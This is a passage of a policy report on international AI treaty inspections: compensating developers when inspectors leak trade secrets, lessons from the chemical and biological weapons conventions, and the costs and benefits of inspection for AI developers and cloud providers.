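The filter's value and significance are weak evidence of whether anyone leaked it. If a published paper had already described the filter, the claim would probably fail. The last factor is the most direct evidence of a leak, but it is weaker in AI than in chemistry because competitors so often reach the same idea independently.

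Even senators who voted for the clause had doubts about it. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), Joe Biden objected that companies could receive public money without showing that their claims were more likely true than not. Patrick Leahy pointed out that it is hard to prove a negative, and expected the government to settle some meritless claims. Dianne Feinstein wanted companies to take reasonable steps to recover the money from the spy or foreign competitor before turning to the Treasury. Congress passed the clause the following year without that requirement.

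The wording would leave two gaps for an AI company. First, the inspector must have acted "under color of the Convention", roughly in an official role. A prosecutor would call a former inspector's sale of a remembered method a private act to overcome immunity, but the government's lawyers could then use the same argument to avoid paying the developer. Second, the disclosure must be unauthorised. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments lawfully receive everything inspectors collect, so a competitor that got the filter from one of them might not have benefited from any unauthorised act by an inspector.

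The developer could also sue in a federal district court for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. A tort claim would suit a case in which an American escort carelessly lost a laptop, because the rules on the first showing mention only the international body's staff. The section doesn't make the developer wait a year to bring a tort claim, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof for one either. For both kinds of claim, the government gives up sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it without its consent.

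### Why a secret can count as property

The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data to register its pesticides. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the agency had to compensate Monsanto if it approved competitors' products using data submitted while the law promised secrecy. A promise of confidentiality in an AI treaty would similarly strengthen a developer's claim to compensation. Musser suggests that regulators who may want to publish information later should avoid promising secrecy, but companies would be unlikely to cooperate with a treaty inspectorate that made no such promise.

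AI companies have few other legal protections for their models. Musser notes that weights come from a mathematical process and lack the human author that American copyright requires, while patents cover only some AI inventions.

An ordinary taking claim over an inspector's leak would probably fail. Courts generally require an authorised government act, and an international inspector who breaks the rules is not a government employee and acts without authorisation. Section 6713 removes this obstacle by treating inspectors' actions under the Convention as actions of the United States for a public purpose.

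Governments also have a reason to want a compensation clause. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and did not provide for compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system in which companies first went to arbitration over the value of their data. Musser concludes that such a procedure makes judges less likely to strike down a whole law.

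In a similar case before the Court of Federal Claims, Vanda Pharmaceuticals alleged that the government gave the dissolution rates of Vanda's drugs to makers of generic versions (Crowell & Moring, *Does Government Disclosure of a Company's Trade Secrets Amount to an Unlawful Taking?*, 2024).

A developer seeking compensation would have to describe its secret precisely. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI claimed the law would force companies to reveal information worth billions of dollars, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but called xAI's description "generalized, abstract", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*.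 xAI has appealed. A novel rule for filtering data could be a trade secret, though the fact that a company filters its data is not, according to Hattingh's *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). A developer claiming such a rule as its secret would therefore have to show the rule itself to the court, under a protective order.

### Recovering the money

If the developer won, the government would try to recover everything it had paid. The Attorney General could sue a foreign state in Washington if the inspector was a national of that state and had acted at its direction, and the state had refused to reimburse the United States. The Attorney General could also go to an international tribunal or the courts of the inspector's country. American companies can separately sue foreign people and businesses that obtained or used the stolen information.

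The section also requires sanctions.

| Who | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | A court has held the United States liable for what the inspector did | At least ten years without American bank loans or controlled exports, and a freeze on property in the United States |
| Foreign person or company | It knowingly helped or encouraged the inspector to disclose the secret | The same |
| Foreign government | The President finds persuasive evidence that it knowingly did so | At least five years without arms sales, most aid, American bank credit or landing rights for its state-owned airlines |

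The government may suspend any of these sanctions in return for full repayment. The President may also waive those on a foreign government to protect national security, but not those on inspectors or companies. An inspector earning $130,000 a year would need more than 15,000 years' pay to reimburse $2 billion.

The sanctions on inspectors apply even if the leak was an accident, so they could discourage people from becoming inspectors. They are also hard to reconcile with inspectors' immunity, since the United States would be punishing someone its courts might not be allowed to try. But a settlement might not count as a finding that the United States was liable, so if the government settled most claims, as Leahy expected, the sanctions might never take effect.

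Mandatory sanctions on governments would probably not survive in a treaty between the United States and China. The United States already refuses to sell China arms and restricts its access to advanced technology, so several of the penalties would change little. Banning state-owned airlines such as Air China would hurt, but China could ban American airlines in return or pass a matching law. An American president who valued the treaty would probably use the waiver, leaving American taxpayers to pay for the leak. Sanctions on a company that knowingly bought a secret are more realistic because they would punish the buyer without treating its country as an offender. The two governments could send any claim against each other to arbitration.

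### What the secret was worth

At the hypothetical site, the training run used 50,000 chips for 6 million seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing cost was $167 million. Most of a $2 billion claim must therefore be for lost business.

The table assumes that the filter earned the developer an extra $100 million a month, all of which the leak wiped out.

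| Method of valuation | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of repeating the training run | The same chips and rent | $167 million |
| Computing that the competitor saved | The filter cut the cost of three such runs by 20% | $100 million |
| Lost profit, short lead | Competitors would have found the method in 4 months | $400 million |
| Lost profit, medium lead | 8 months | $800 million |
| Lost profit, long lead | 20 months | $2 billion |

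The developer would need to show that it would have kept its lead for 20 months. That would be very hard for stolen weights, because the lead they give probably lasts only three or four months. The lead from a method can last longer, but the developer might have kept some of the extra profit if only one competitor had the filter.

Waymo's case against Uber shows that a company may claim far more than it finally receives. Waymo put its damages for one of its self-driving secrets at about $1.9 billion. In 2018 it settled the whole case for Uber shares worth about $245 million, or 13% of that figure. The settlement partly reflected the risk of losing at trial, so it doesn't directly measure what the secrets were worth.

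A court would normally value property as of the date of the taking and add interest, so the award wouldn't shrink just because the filter became obsolete during the case. But the money would arrive after at least a year of diplomacy and probably several years of litigation, which might be too late for a small developer.

### Paying for coincidences

The shifting burden of proof could make the government pay for leaks that never happened. In the earlier example, competitors acquired 31 of the 100 methods that inspectors saw in a year, but only one through a leak. If every match counted as a first showing and the government couldn't disprove a leak in any of these cases, it would have to pay all 31 claims. At $100 million a claim, that would cost $3.1 billion.

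The law could make the first showing stricter by requiring the competitor's version to share an arbitrary detail, such as the filter's odd cut-off value. If each of the 30 independent discoveries had a 1% chance of matching by accident, an average of 0.3 would share the detail, in addition to the leaked method, and the expected cost would fall to $130 million. But a company would get nothing if its competitor had changed the cut-off value.

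The government's best defence would be the competitor's dated research notes, but it may have no power to obtain them from a foreign company. One alternative to an all-or-nothing decision is to multiply the developer's loss by the probability, given the evidence, that an inspector leaked the secret. If the loss was $800 million and the probability was 77%, the developer would receive $616 million. However, this method would also pay some companies that lost nothing to an inspector.

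### Tenants and very large losses

A taking claim would be a poor fit for the harm caused if a hospital's files leaked from the audit machine. The hospital could claim for its own proprietary information, but most of the harm would fall on patients, whose records aren't trade secrets. They would have to sue in tort. California's medical privacy law lets patients claim $1,000 each for a negligent release without proving that it harmed them, so a leak of 200,000 records could cost $200 million. The cloud provider might also lose customers who feared another inspection, and section 6713 probably wouldn't cover that loss. An AI law should let tenants and their customers claim directly, because a provider might settle cheaply to keep the incident quiet.

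The United States could afford a $2 billion judgment. It has a permanent fund for paying court judgments and has already paid power companies more than $10 billion for failing to collect their used nuclear fuel. An inspectorate the size of the OPCW, whose annual budget is less than €100 million, could not. A small country that hosted a large data centre might also struggle to pay.

### How other countries divide the loss

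Germany chose a more cautious version of state liability. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), the government's bill to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, makes Germany liable for harm an inspector causes, even outside inspection work, as if one of its own employees had caused it. Claimants apply to the federal export office, or to the regional defence administration after a military inspection, and can then go to the ordinary courts.

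Under the usual German rules, the company would have to show that the inspector deliberately or carelessly breached an official duty. If the breach was careless rather than deliberate, the state pays only when the company can't recover the money elsewhere. These rules are close to what Feinstein wanted. They cost taxpayers less than the American system, but a company that can't prove how its secret got out would probably receive nothing.

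Australia refuses to compensate companies. Section 103 of its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* provides that nothing in the Act makes the country liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do in Australia, so an Australian company would have to seek compensation from the inspector or the competitor.

A developer that rents chips abroad might get no compensation under the host country's law, even if its home country's law is generous. Developers might therefore move their most sensitive work to countries that pay. An AI treaty should set a minimum level of compensation and make one government, probably the host, responsible for the first payment.

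### Alternatives to suing the government

**An international fund** could compensate a company without first deciding which state was to blame. Companies that receive oil by sea already finance international funds that can pay up to about $1 billion for a tanker spill in the countries with the most cover. If an AI treaty covered 20 million chips and charged $10 a year for each, it would raise $200 million a year. The hypothetical site would pay $1 million, or less than 0.1% of the rental value of its chips. But a single $2 billion award would use up ten years' contributions, so the fund would need a cap on each claim. Companies would also be paying for their competitors' losses, so they might object to generous awards.

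**Insurance** would work better for tenants' losses than for the loss of training methods. If one inspection in 1,000 caused an $800 million loss, the average loss would be $800,000 per inspection, and the insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and the uncertainty. There is no history of AI inspections from which to estimate the true rate. Cyber insurance often excludes the lost value of trade secrets, and some policies exclude state-backed attacks.

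**A bond** would require states to deposit money before inspections began, so that arbitrators could pay a company without waiting for a hostile government to cooperate. After the hostage crisis, a 1981 agreement between the United States and Iran put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into a similar account for paying awards to American claimants, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants received more than $2 billion, although Iran later stopped keeping the account at the required level. The United States and China could deposit equal amounts, which would be easier to accept than automatic sanctions.

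**Fixed damages** would avoid arguments about value. A treaty might set $1,000 for each exposed patient record and $50 million for each leaked training method. Small claimants could get paid quickly. But $50 million would be far too little for a filter worth $800 million, and too much for a minor trick. Fixed sums are therefore better for personal data, or as a first payment while arbitrators value a method.

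**An injunction**, a court order forbidding the competitor to use the secret, could prevent some of the loss. American judges can make the order last about as long as the competitor would have needed to discover the method on its own. The order would need to come quickly, because little can be protected once the method is generally known. The inspectorate could help by using an audit machine to check the competitor's code for the filter, but only if the treaty allowed such checks in commercial disputes.

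An American injunction would have little effect on a Chinese company that used the filter only in China, so the treaty would have to make each member's courts enforce such orders. Judges would also have to decide what to do with a model the competitor had already trained using the filter. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Deleting a frontier model because of one stolen filter would be much more drastic, and could cost the competitor more than the developer had lost. A court could instead let the competitor keep the model but require it to pay a royalty and ban it from using the filter in its next training run.

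## Why chemical companies accepted inspection and drug companies resisted it

The American chemical industry spent more than a decade helping diplomats write the Chemical Weapons Convention, then lobbied the Senate to approve it. In the late 1990s, American drug companies faced a proposal for similar inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. They accepted inspections that followed a formal accusation but opposed routine visits. The United States rejected the whole proposal in 2001.

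### How the chemical industry joined the talks

Chemical companies had not always supported arms control. In the 1920s some of them successfully lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, traces the change to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

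The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of the country's chemical production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. American companies no longer made these weapons, so they would lose no business under a ban, and opposing one would look bad. The association also preferred helping to write the treaty to accepting one written by others. Executives from ten companies met regularly with American officials, and from 1989 an international industry group advised the negotiators in Geneva. Their advice helped shape the treaty's rules on access and confidentiality.

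In June 1991 the industry even asked for wider inspections. The draft treaty covered plants that made certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons, which would spread the burden more evenly and make cheating harder. The American government liked the idea at first, then worried about exposing its own secret military sites and helped narrow it.

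### The spy at the Monsanto plant

The government and companies tested the rules in trial inspections before the treaty was finished. At Monsanto's plant in Luling, Louisiana, the inspection team included a Monsanto engineer, unfamiliar with the plant, whose task was to spy on it. By looking at the equipment and auditing records, the engineer learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

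The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, did no normal inspection work and was supervised less than the rest of the team. But a security expert told the office that a real spy would arrive knowing a lot about the plant, with a list of specific questions.

The office concluded that inspections "may only marginally increase" the threat of industrial espionage. Thieves already had easier methods, such as bribing an employee. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that responded reported attempts to steal their information. The sample was small, and companies with attempts to report may have been more likely to answer. The office's conclusion was also a forecast, since no treaty inspection had yet taken place.

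Chemical companies' confidence in inspection depended on careful preparation. A company would have to decide exactly what it needed to hide about a machine, such as its size, shape or existence. It could train senior managers as escorts and keep separate production records for the chemicals the treaty covered, so that inspectors had no reason to look at the others. Small specialist firms had the most to lose, because their survival could depend on a single process that a trained inspector might recognise by sight.

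### The Senate debate in 1997

The fears were still strong when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the treaty on 15 April 1997 (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Committee chairman Jesse Helms warned that officials from Iran and China might demand to go through companies' records. He also argued that the CMA spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. A witness who opposed the treaty submitted letters from executives at two companies, one of them Sterling Chemicals, although another Sterling executive had just signed the CMA's letter of support.

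The CMA's president, Fred Webber, replied that a third of its members had annual sales below $100 million. He said that protecting confidential information had been the industry's top priority and that companies had repeatedly put the inspection procedures through "live fire tests". Only about 200 facilities would have to both file reports and admit inspectors. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial sites a year, so inspectors would visit each of those facilities about once every five years on average.

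The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a client advisory from the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro, described the loss of confidential information and intrusive inspections by foreigners as the most troublesome issues for industry, ahead of costs and trade restrictions. Senators had tried to address the loss of information by providing for the United States to withhold funding unless immunity was waived for anyone who misused confidential business information.

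### What the drug companies wanted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary agreement, that would add one. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, sets out the conditions of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's main trade association. PhRMA supported the aim of the talks but wanted the following limits:

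- Inspectors would come only after an allegation that someone had broken the treaty.
- Three-quarters of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection.
- The company would have the final say on which information was proprietary.
- The inspected state would have to accept each inspector.

These terms were much stricter than those for chemical plants, which receive routine inspections without any accusation. Yet PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization had both supported the chemical treaty, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a document from the ratification campaign. They may have given up little by supporting it, because it exempted plants that made organic chemicals through biological processes.

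By August 2000 the draft protocol contained managed-access rules almost identical to those for chemical plants. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), explained where PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists agreed. Both accepted annual declarations and inspections after an accusation, and both wanted American law to let a site's managers, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see. But the Federation thought visits without an accusation were essential, while PhRMA thought the risk to secrets and reputations outweighed the value of such visits.

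Drug companies had become warier of international inspections after a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The visit took place under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the State Department handled it poorly.

Trial visits might have restored some confidence. Legislation that Congress considered in 1999 called for a series of them at commercial plants, both during and after the negotiations. No American equivalent of the Monsanto exercise seems to have taken place before the talks collapsed. CSIS, a Washington research centre, later brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug companies to plan trial inspections (CSIS 2004). They built on work by earlier industry experts who disputed the common view that effective monitoring would inevitably expose trade or defence secrets, so PhRMA's position was not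 the only one within the industry.

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

Commercial secrecy was one of several reasons the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. In the statement that Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, the United States objected that the protocol would not improve its ability to check compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

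Two weeks earlier, officials had emphasised other problems at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). Mahley warned against letting the protocol weaken export controls. Some developing countries wanted to replace the Australia Group, in which about 30 industrialised states coordinate controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Edward Lacey of the State Department argued that the treaty was inherently difficult to verify because it bans purposes rather than particular organisms or machines.

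The government also had secrets to protect. American agencies could not agree on a position for the first three years of the talks. Tucker reports that the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted less intrusive inspections, which would protect biodefence and other military programmes as well as companies. White House staff wanted more intrusive ones. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including tests of a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Some later writers have suggested that officials rejected the protocol mainly to hide such work, but the public statements don't establish that.

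Other governments also contributed to the protocol's failure. Russia, China and Pakistan sought tighter limits on inspectors' access. Hard-line developing countries were no keener on a protocol than the United States seemed to be, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*. Ward (2004) blames the flawed mandate that states gave the negotiators in 1994. The documents show that drug companies helped make the American position more cautious, but they don't show that the companies' support could have saved the protocol.

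The biological treaty still has no formal verification system, according to NTI.

### Testing the explanations

**Trade penalties** gave chemical companies a good reason to want ratification, but they don't explain why the industry first supported a ban. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, mainly to penalise them for not joining (CBW Conventions Bulletin, 2007). In a letter reproduced in *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that staying out could cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales, and Clinton (1997) made the same argument. A loss of $600 million would have been 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports. But the CMA had supported a ban since 1978, long before the treaty was finished.

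Opponents suspected a different commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber angrily denied this. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that the treaty might eventually loosen export controls among its members. That would give companies a strong incentive to support the treaty, but this is not evidence that they wanted to arm Iran.

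Reputation gave chemical companies a reason to accept inspection and drug companies a reason to resist it. Chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from napalm and Agent Orange, so supporting the treaty was good publicity. Drug companies worried that a visit from weapons inspectors would itself make them look guilty, a fear PhRMA stated at the time. The evidence about the chemical companies' motives is slightly weaker because it comes partly from the industry's own later accounts.

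Lawful work is harder to distinguish from banned work in biology than in chemistry, as the officials who opposed the protocol emphasised. A military stock of chemical weapons takes tons of material, while a few kilograms of dried anthrax could be enough for an effective weapon. A 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. A vaccine maker may have to produce large amounts of botulinum toxin before making it harmless, so an inspector who found the toxin would still have to work out what it was for. Chemistry has similar problems, since a solvent used in ballpoint ink can be turned into mustard agent in one step. The difference is one of degree, but it helps explain why American officials doubted that routine visits would catch anyone.

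A single secret was probably worth more to a drug company than to a chemical company. The Office of Technology Assessment put the average cost of developing a pesticide at $25 million and a new drug at about $194 million, although the drug figure also includes the cost of tying up money for years. PhRMA's strongest example was the genetically engineered microbe that makes human insulin. Its DNA sequences were reportedly worth more than $1 billion. A living microbe is also easy to steal, because a thief can grow more from a tiny sample.

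But drug companies did accept some foreign inspectors. British regulators periodically inspected a few American plants that made sterile drugs, and the companies paid for the visits. The regulators gave one to two months' notice and needed a company's permission before releasing any information. In return, the company could sell the drugs in Britain. A visit under the biological protocol offered no such reward, so the value of the secrets can't fully explain why drug companies resisted it.

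Tucker favours **early involvement in drafting** as the explanation. American negotiators invited the CMA to advise them in 1978 and built trust over several years. But the White House largely left PhRMA out, and did not consult it on the new negotiating position that President Clinton announced in January 1998. The difference in treatment is well documented, but its effect is open to interpretation. Tucker had worked on the 1993 congressional study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

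An industry's attitude may partly explain its involvement. Chemical companies joined the talks because they expected a treaty and had little to lose from a ban, which also made them easier to work with. PhRMA still opposed routine visits after helping to write detailed proposals for American law. Earlier consultation might have led to better trial inspections and less hostility, but nobody can show that it would have changed PhRMA's position.

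### Where AI resembles each industry

AI has features of both cases, and the resemblance depends partly on which rule inspectors are checking.

| Feature | Like chemicals | Like drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of banned work | A very large training run needs thousands of chips | An experiment on a forbidden method may need only a few |
| What the rule covers | A limit on operations applies whatever the developer's purpose | A ban on dangerous research may require judging what a project is for |
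| What a thief could take | Records of suppliers, equipment and production | Weights, which contain the finished model as a microbe contains its DNA |
| Trade | A treaty could restrict chip sales to countries outside it | A treaty without such limits would give companies less reason to join |
| Government secrets | Some military sites, which negotiators partly kept out of routine inspections | Defence work that uses much the same tools as commercial work |

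A limit on training at the hypothetical site looks more like the chemical case, because inspectors can count the chips. But the weights are closer to the insulin microbe, because a thief could use them without learning how the developer made them. The audit machine would give the weights a protection that neither industry had.

Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to use any doubt left by limited access to demand more assurance. In the biological weapons talks, drug companies wanted tight limits on access, and the American government then rejected the protocol partly because it didn't think inspections would catch cheats. An AI treaty could face both company demands for limited access and government doubts about whether inspections would work, especially if it restricted research.

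Negotiators of an AI treaty can still choose when to involve companies and test the procedures, because no treaty talks have fixed the rules. They could repeat Monsanto's exercise by asking an engineer from another company to learn as much as possible during a mock inspection of a data centre. The engineer would need to work under the same duties, supervision and time limits as a real inspector, and report the results only to the company that owned the secrets.

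## What AI developers and cloud providers gain and lose from inspection

Chemical companies could support a treaty partly because they no longer made the weapons it banned. An AI treaty would restrict work developers do every day, and some companies would lose much more than others. The developer with the best model may want its rivals held to the same limit, while a cloud provider mainly wants to keep its customers.

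### Five kinds of business

| Business | Main costs | Main gains |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Leaked methods; a delayed release while rivals catch up | Rivals obey the same limit; lighter rules than a ban; public trust |
| Follower | Fixed costs spread over fewer chips; a limit could freeze its position | Leaders slow down; access to markets that require inspection |
| Open-weight developer | Leaked methods; a possible ban on publishing weights | Evidence that its models are safe enough for cautious customers |
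| Cloud provider | Downtime; tenants who leave; less demand for large training runs | Permission to host chips in more countries |
| Chip maker | Buyers who fear built-in spying; fewer chips sold under a strict limit | Exports that governments would otherwise block |

The alternatives to inspection might be worse for a leading developer. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would forbid the hypothetical site's training run. A treaty that let the run proceed under inspection would harm the developer much less.

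Delay is expensive because developers earn nothing from a model before its release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider allowing up to 30 days for government access when planning a release. Under the voluntary review that the White House agreed with companies in August, employees would also reportedly have limited access to a submitted model (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). This would slow research at a company that relies on its newest model for that work.

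Inspection could help AI companies reassure a sceptical public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans surveyed worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that slowing down to focus on safety is worth the cost to maintain confidence in American developers (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Neither source shows that customers would pay more for an inspected model.

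A developer that is behind the leader has less to fear from leaks and might benefit if the leader's secrets leaked. But a limit on the size of training runs could stop it from catching up, especially if the leader had finished a larger run before the treaty began.

Open-weight developers would lose little if inspectors leaked their weights after release. The treaty's rules are a greater risk to them. Nobody can recall published weights, so a treaty that let inspectors halt a model's deployment might have to ban publishing the weights of the most capable models.

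A cloud provider could lose money even if no secret leaked. If tenants using 5% of the site's other 50,000 chips left because of inspections and nobody replaced them, the provider would lose about $44 million a year in rent, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

### When inspection pays

A company gains from inspection when:

benefit of binding rivals > compliance cost + added chance of a leak × loss from the leak

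Suppose the hypothetical developer would start one extra training run a year only because it fears that rivals are doing the same. The run would cost $167 million in computing. Suppose also that inspection has a 40% chance of convincing the developer that its rivals are respecting the limit, in which case it would skip the run. The expected saving is 0.4 × $167 million, or about $67 million a year.

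Its compliance costs might be:

- $13.1 million to rent the 750 chips in the audit machine's three clusters
- $1.5 million to recreate training states for one set of 29 reruns
- $4.8 million for two days of downtime
- $10.5 million for staff, lawyers and a guarded room

These costs come to about $30 million. If inspection adds a 2% chance each year of leaking a method worth $800 million, the expected loss is another $16 million. Subtracting both from the gains leaves the developer $21 million ahead.

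| Change | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67 million | $46 million | +$21 million |
| The chance of a leak rises to 5% | $67 million | $70 million | −$3 million |
| The method is worth $2 billion | $67 million | $70 million | −$3 million |
| Inspection convinces the developer only 25% of the time | $42 million | $46 million | −$4 million |
| The developer also loses $100 million because its release is a month late | $67 million | $146 million | −$79 million |

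The answer reverses once the chance of a leak exceeds 4.6%. Nobody has the records needed to estimate that chance, so a developer and a government could use the same formula in good faith and still disagree about the treaty.

Export controls can also reduce what a developer gains from inspection. If they already gave the developer a 15% chance of skipping the extra run, inspection would raise that chance by only 25 percentage points and would no longer be worthwhile. American developers can support controls that restrain Chinese competitors without letting anyone see their code. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on Chinese laboratories' access to advanced computing, and for action against their distillation of American models.

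Inspection that benefits the leader could leave a smaller developer worse off. Suppose a developer has 5,000 chips, its extra run costs a tenth as much as the leader's, its secrets are worth a tenth as much, and it pays a tenth as much in total for the audit machine, reruns and downtime. It would still need the full $10.5 million of staff, lawyers and secure space. It would save $6.7 million a year and lose $14 million, for a net loss of $7.3 million.

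The formula leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do to everyone else. A treaty may be worth having even if every company loses money on it, but governments would then have to compel the companies to take part or pay them to do so.

### How companies can shape the rules

Companies know more than most governments about training large models, so negotiators will need their advice. A company's proposal can protect a real secret, give the company an advantage, or do both.

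| Proposal | Honest reason | Self-serving use | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineers write the technical standards | They know which tests will work | Tests suit their own equipment and burden competitors | Publish drafts and pay for the work with neutral money |
| Companies supply the experts | Few other people understand frontier training | Inspectors protect a past or future employer | Cooling-off periods and permanent bans on inspecting a former employer |
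| Small models or companies are exempt | They pose less risk and can't afford the cost | A company sets the line just above its own models | Review the line every year |
| Secrecy covers a broad range of information | Several harmless facts may reveal a method | The company hides a violation | Let inspectors decide whether other proof is good enough |
| A national body does the checking | Fewer foreigners see the secrets | A friendly government overlooks a breach | International rechecks |
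| Voluntary audits come first | Both sides can find mistakes cheaply | The company postpones binding rules indefinitely | Fix the date when audits become compulsory |

A company's motive is hard to establish, but negotiators don't need to know it if the safeguard works whatever the motive is. The company's response when offered the safeguard is still some evidence. As in disputes during a visit, a company that rejects every alternative deserves more suspicion, and so does one that wants the rule to apply only to its competitors.

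*We Must Pace the Frontier* shows how the two motives can coincide. In it, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI is improving faster than developers can make it safe, and that a coordinated slowdown would give them time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's position, but that possibility has no bearing on whether Amodei is right about the danger.

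Huxiu's *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告* (2026), a Chinese article about a similar appeal from AI companies' employees, accepts both explanations. It says that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would help large ones keep their position, but also that the employees really had seen AI's abilities exceed people's capacity to check and repair it.

### American companies' positions at home

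The Trump administration has mostly left companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
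3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". He doubted that outsiders could do much more, and told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

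The accord is weak evidence that the companies that signed it would accept treaty inspection. Each company can choose its own auditor, the auditor need not report to a government, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. But the companies have conceded that their own assurances are not enough, and governments could build on that concession.

Several of these companies also have close political ties to the administration. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. A foreign government would have reason to doubt an American national authority that worked closely with these companies, though this doesn't prove that the donations led to voluntary rules.

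Anthropic has published the most detailed proposals of any signatory, and a leaked bill shows how they changed when the company took them to Congress. In June, Anthropic (2026) set out its Advanced AI Framework, which would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators could publish their views but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A developer could redact trade secrets from its public reports, but an evaluator would see the full version and assess whether the redactions were appropriate.

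On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The table compares the bill with the framework, based on the description in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Paying evaluators | Suggests government or pooled funding, and perhaps random assignment | Developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
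| Blocking a model | Offers several options, including a ban on releasing more models until the developer corrects a violation | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| State laws | Congress should override them only if federal rules match or exceed the framework's strongest measures | Overrides some state AI laws |

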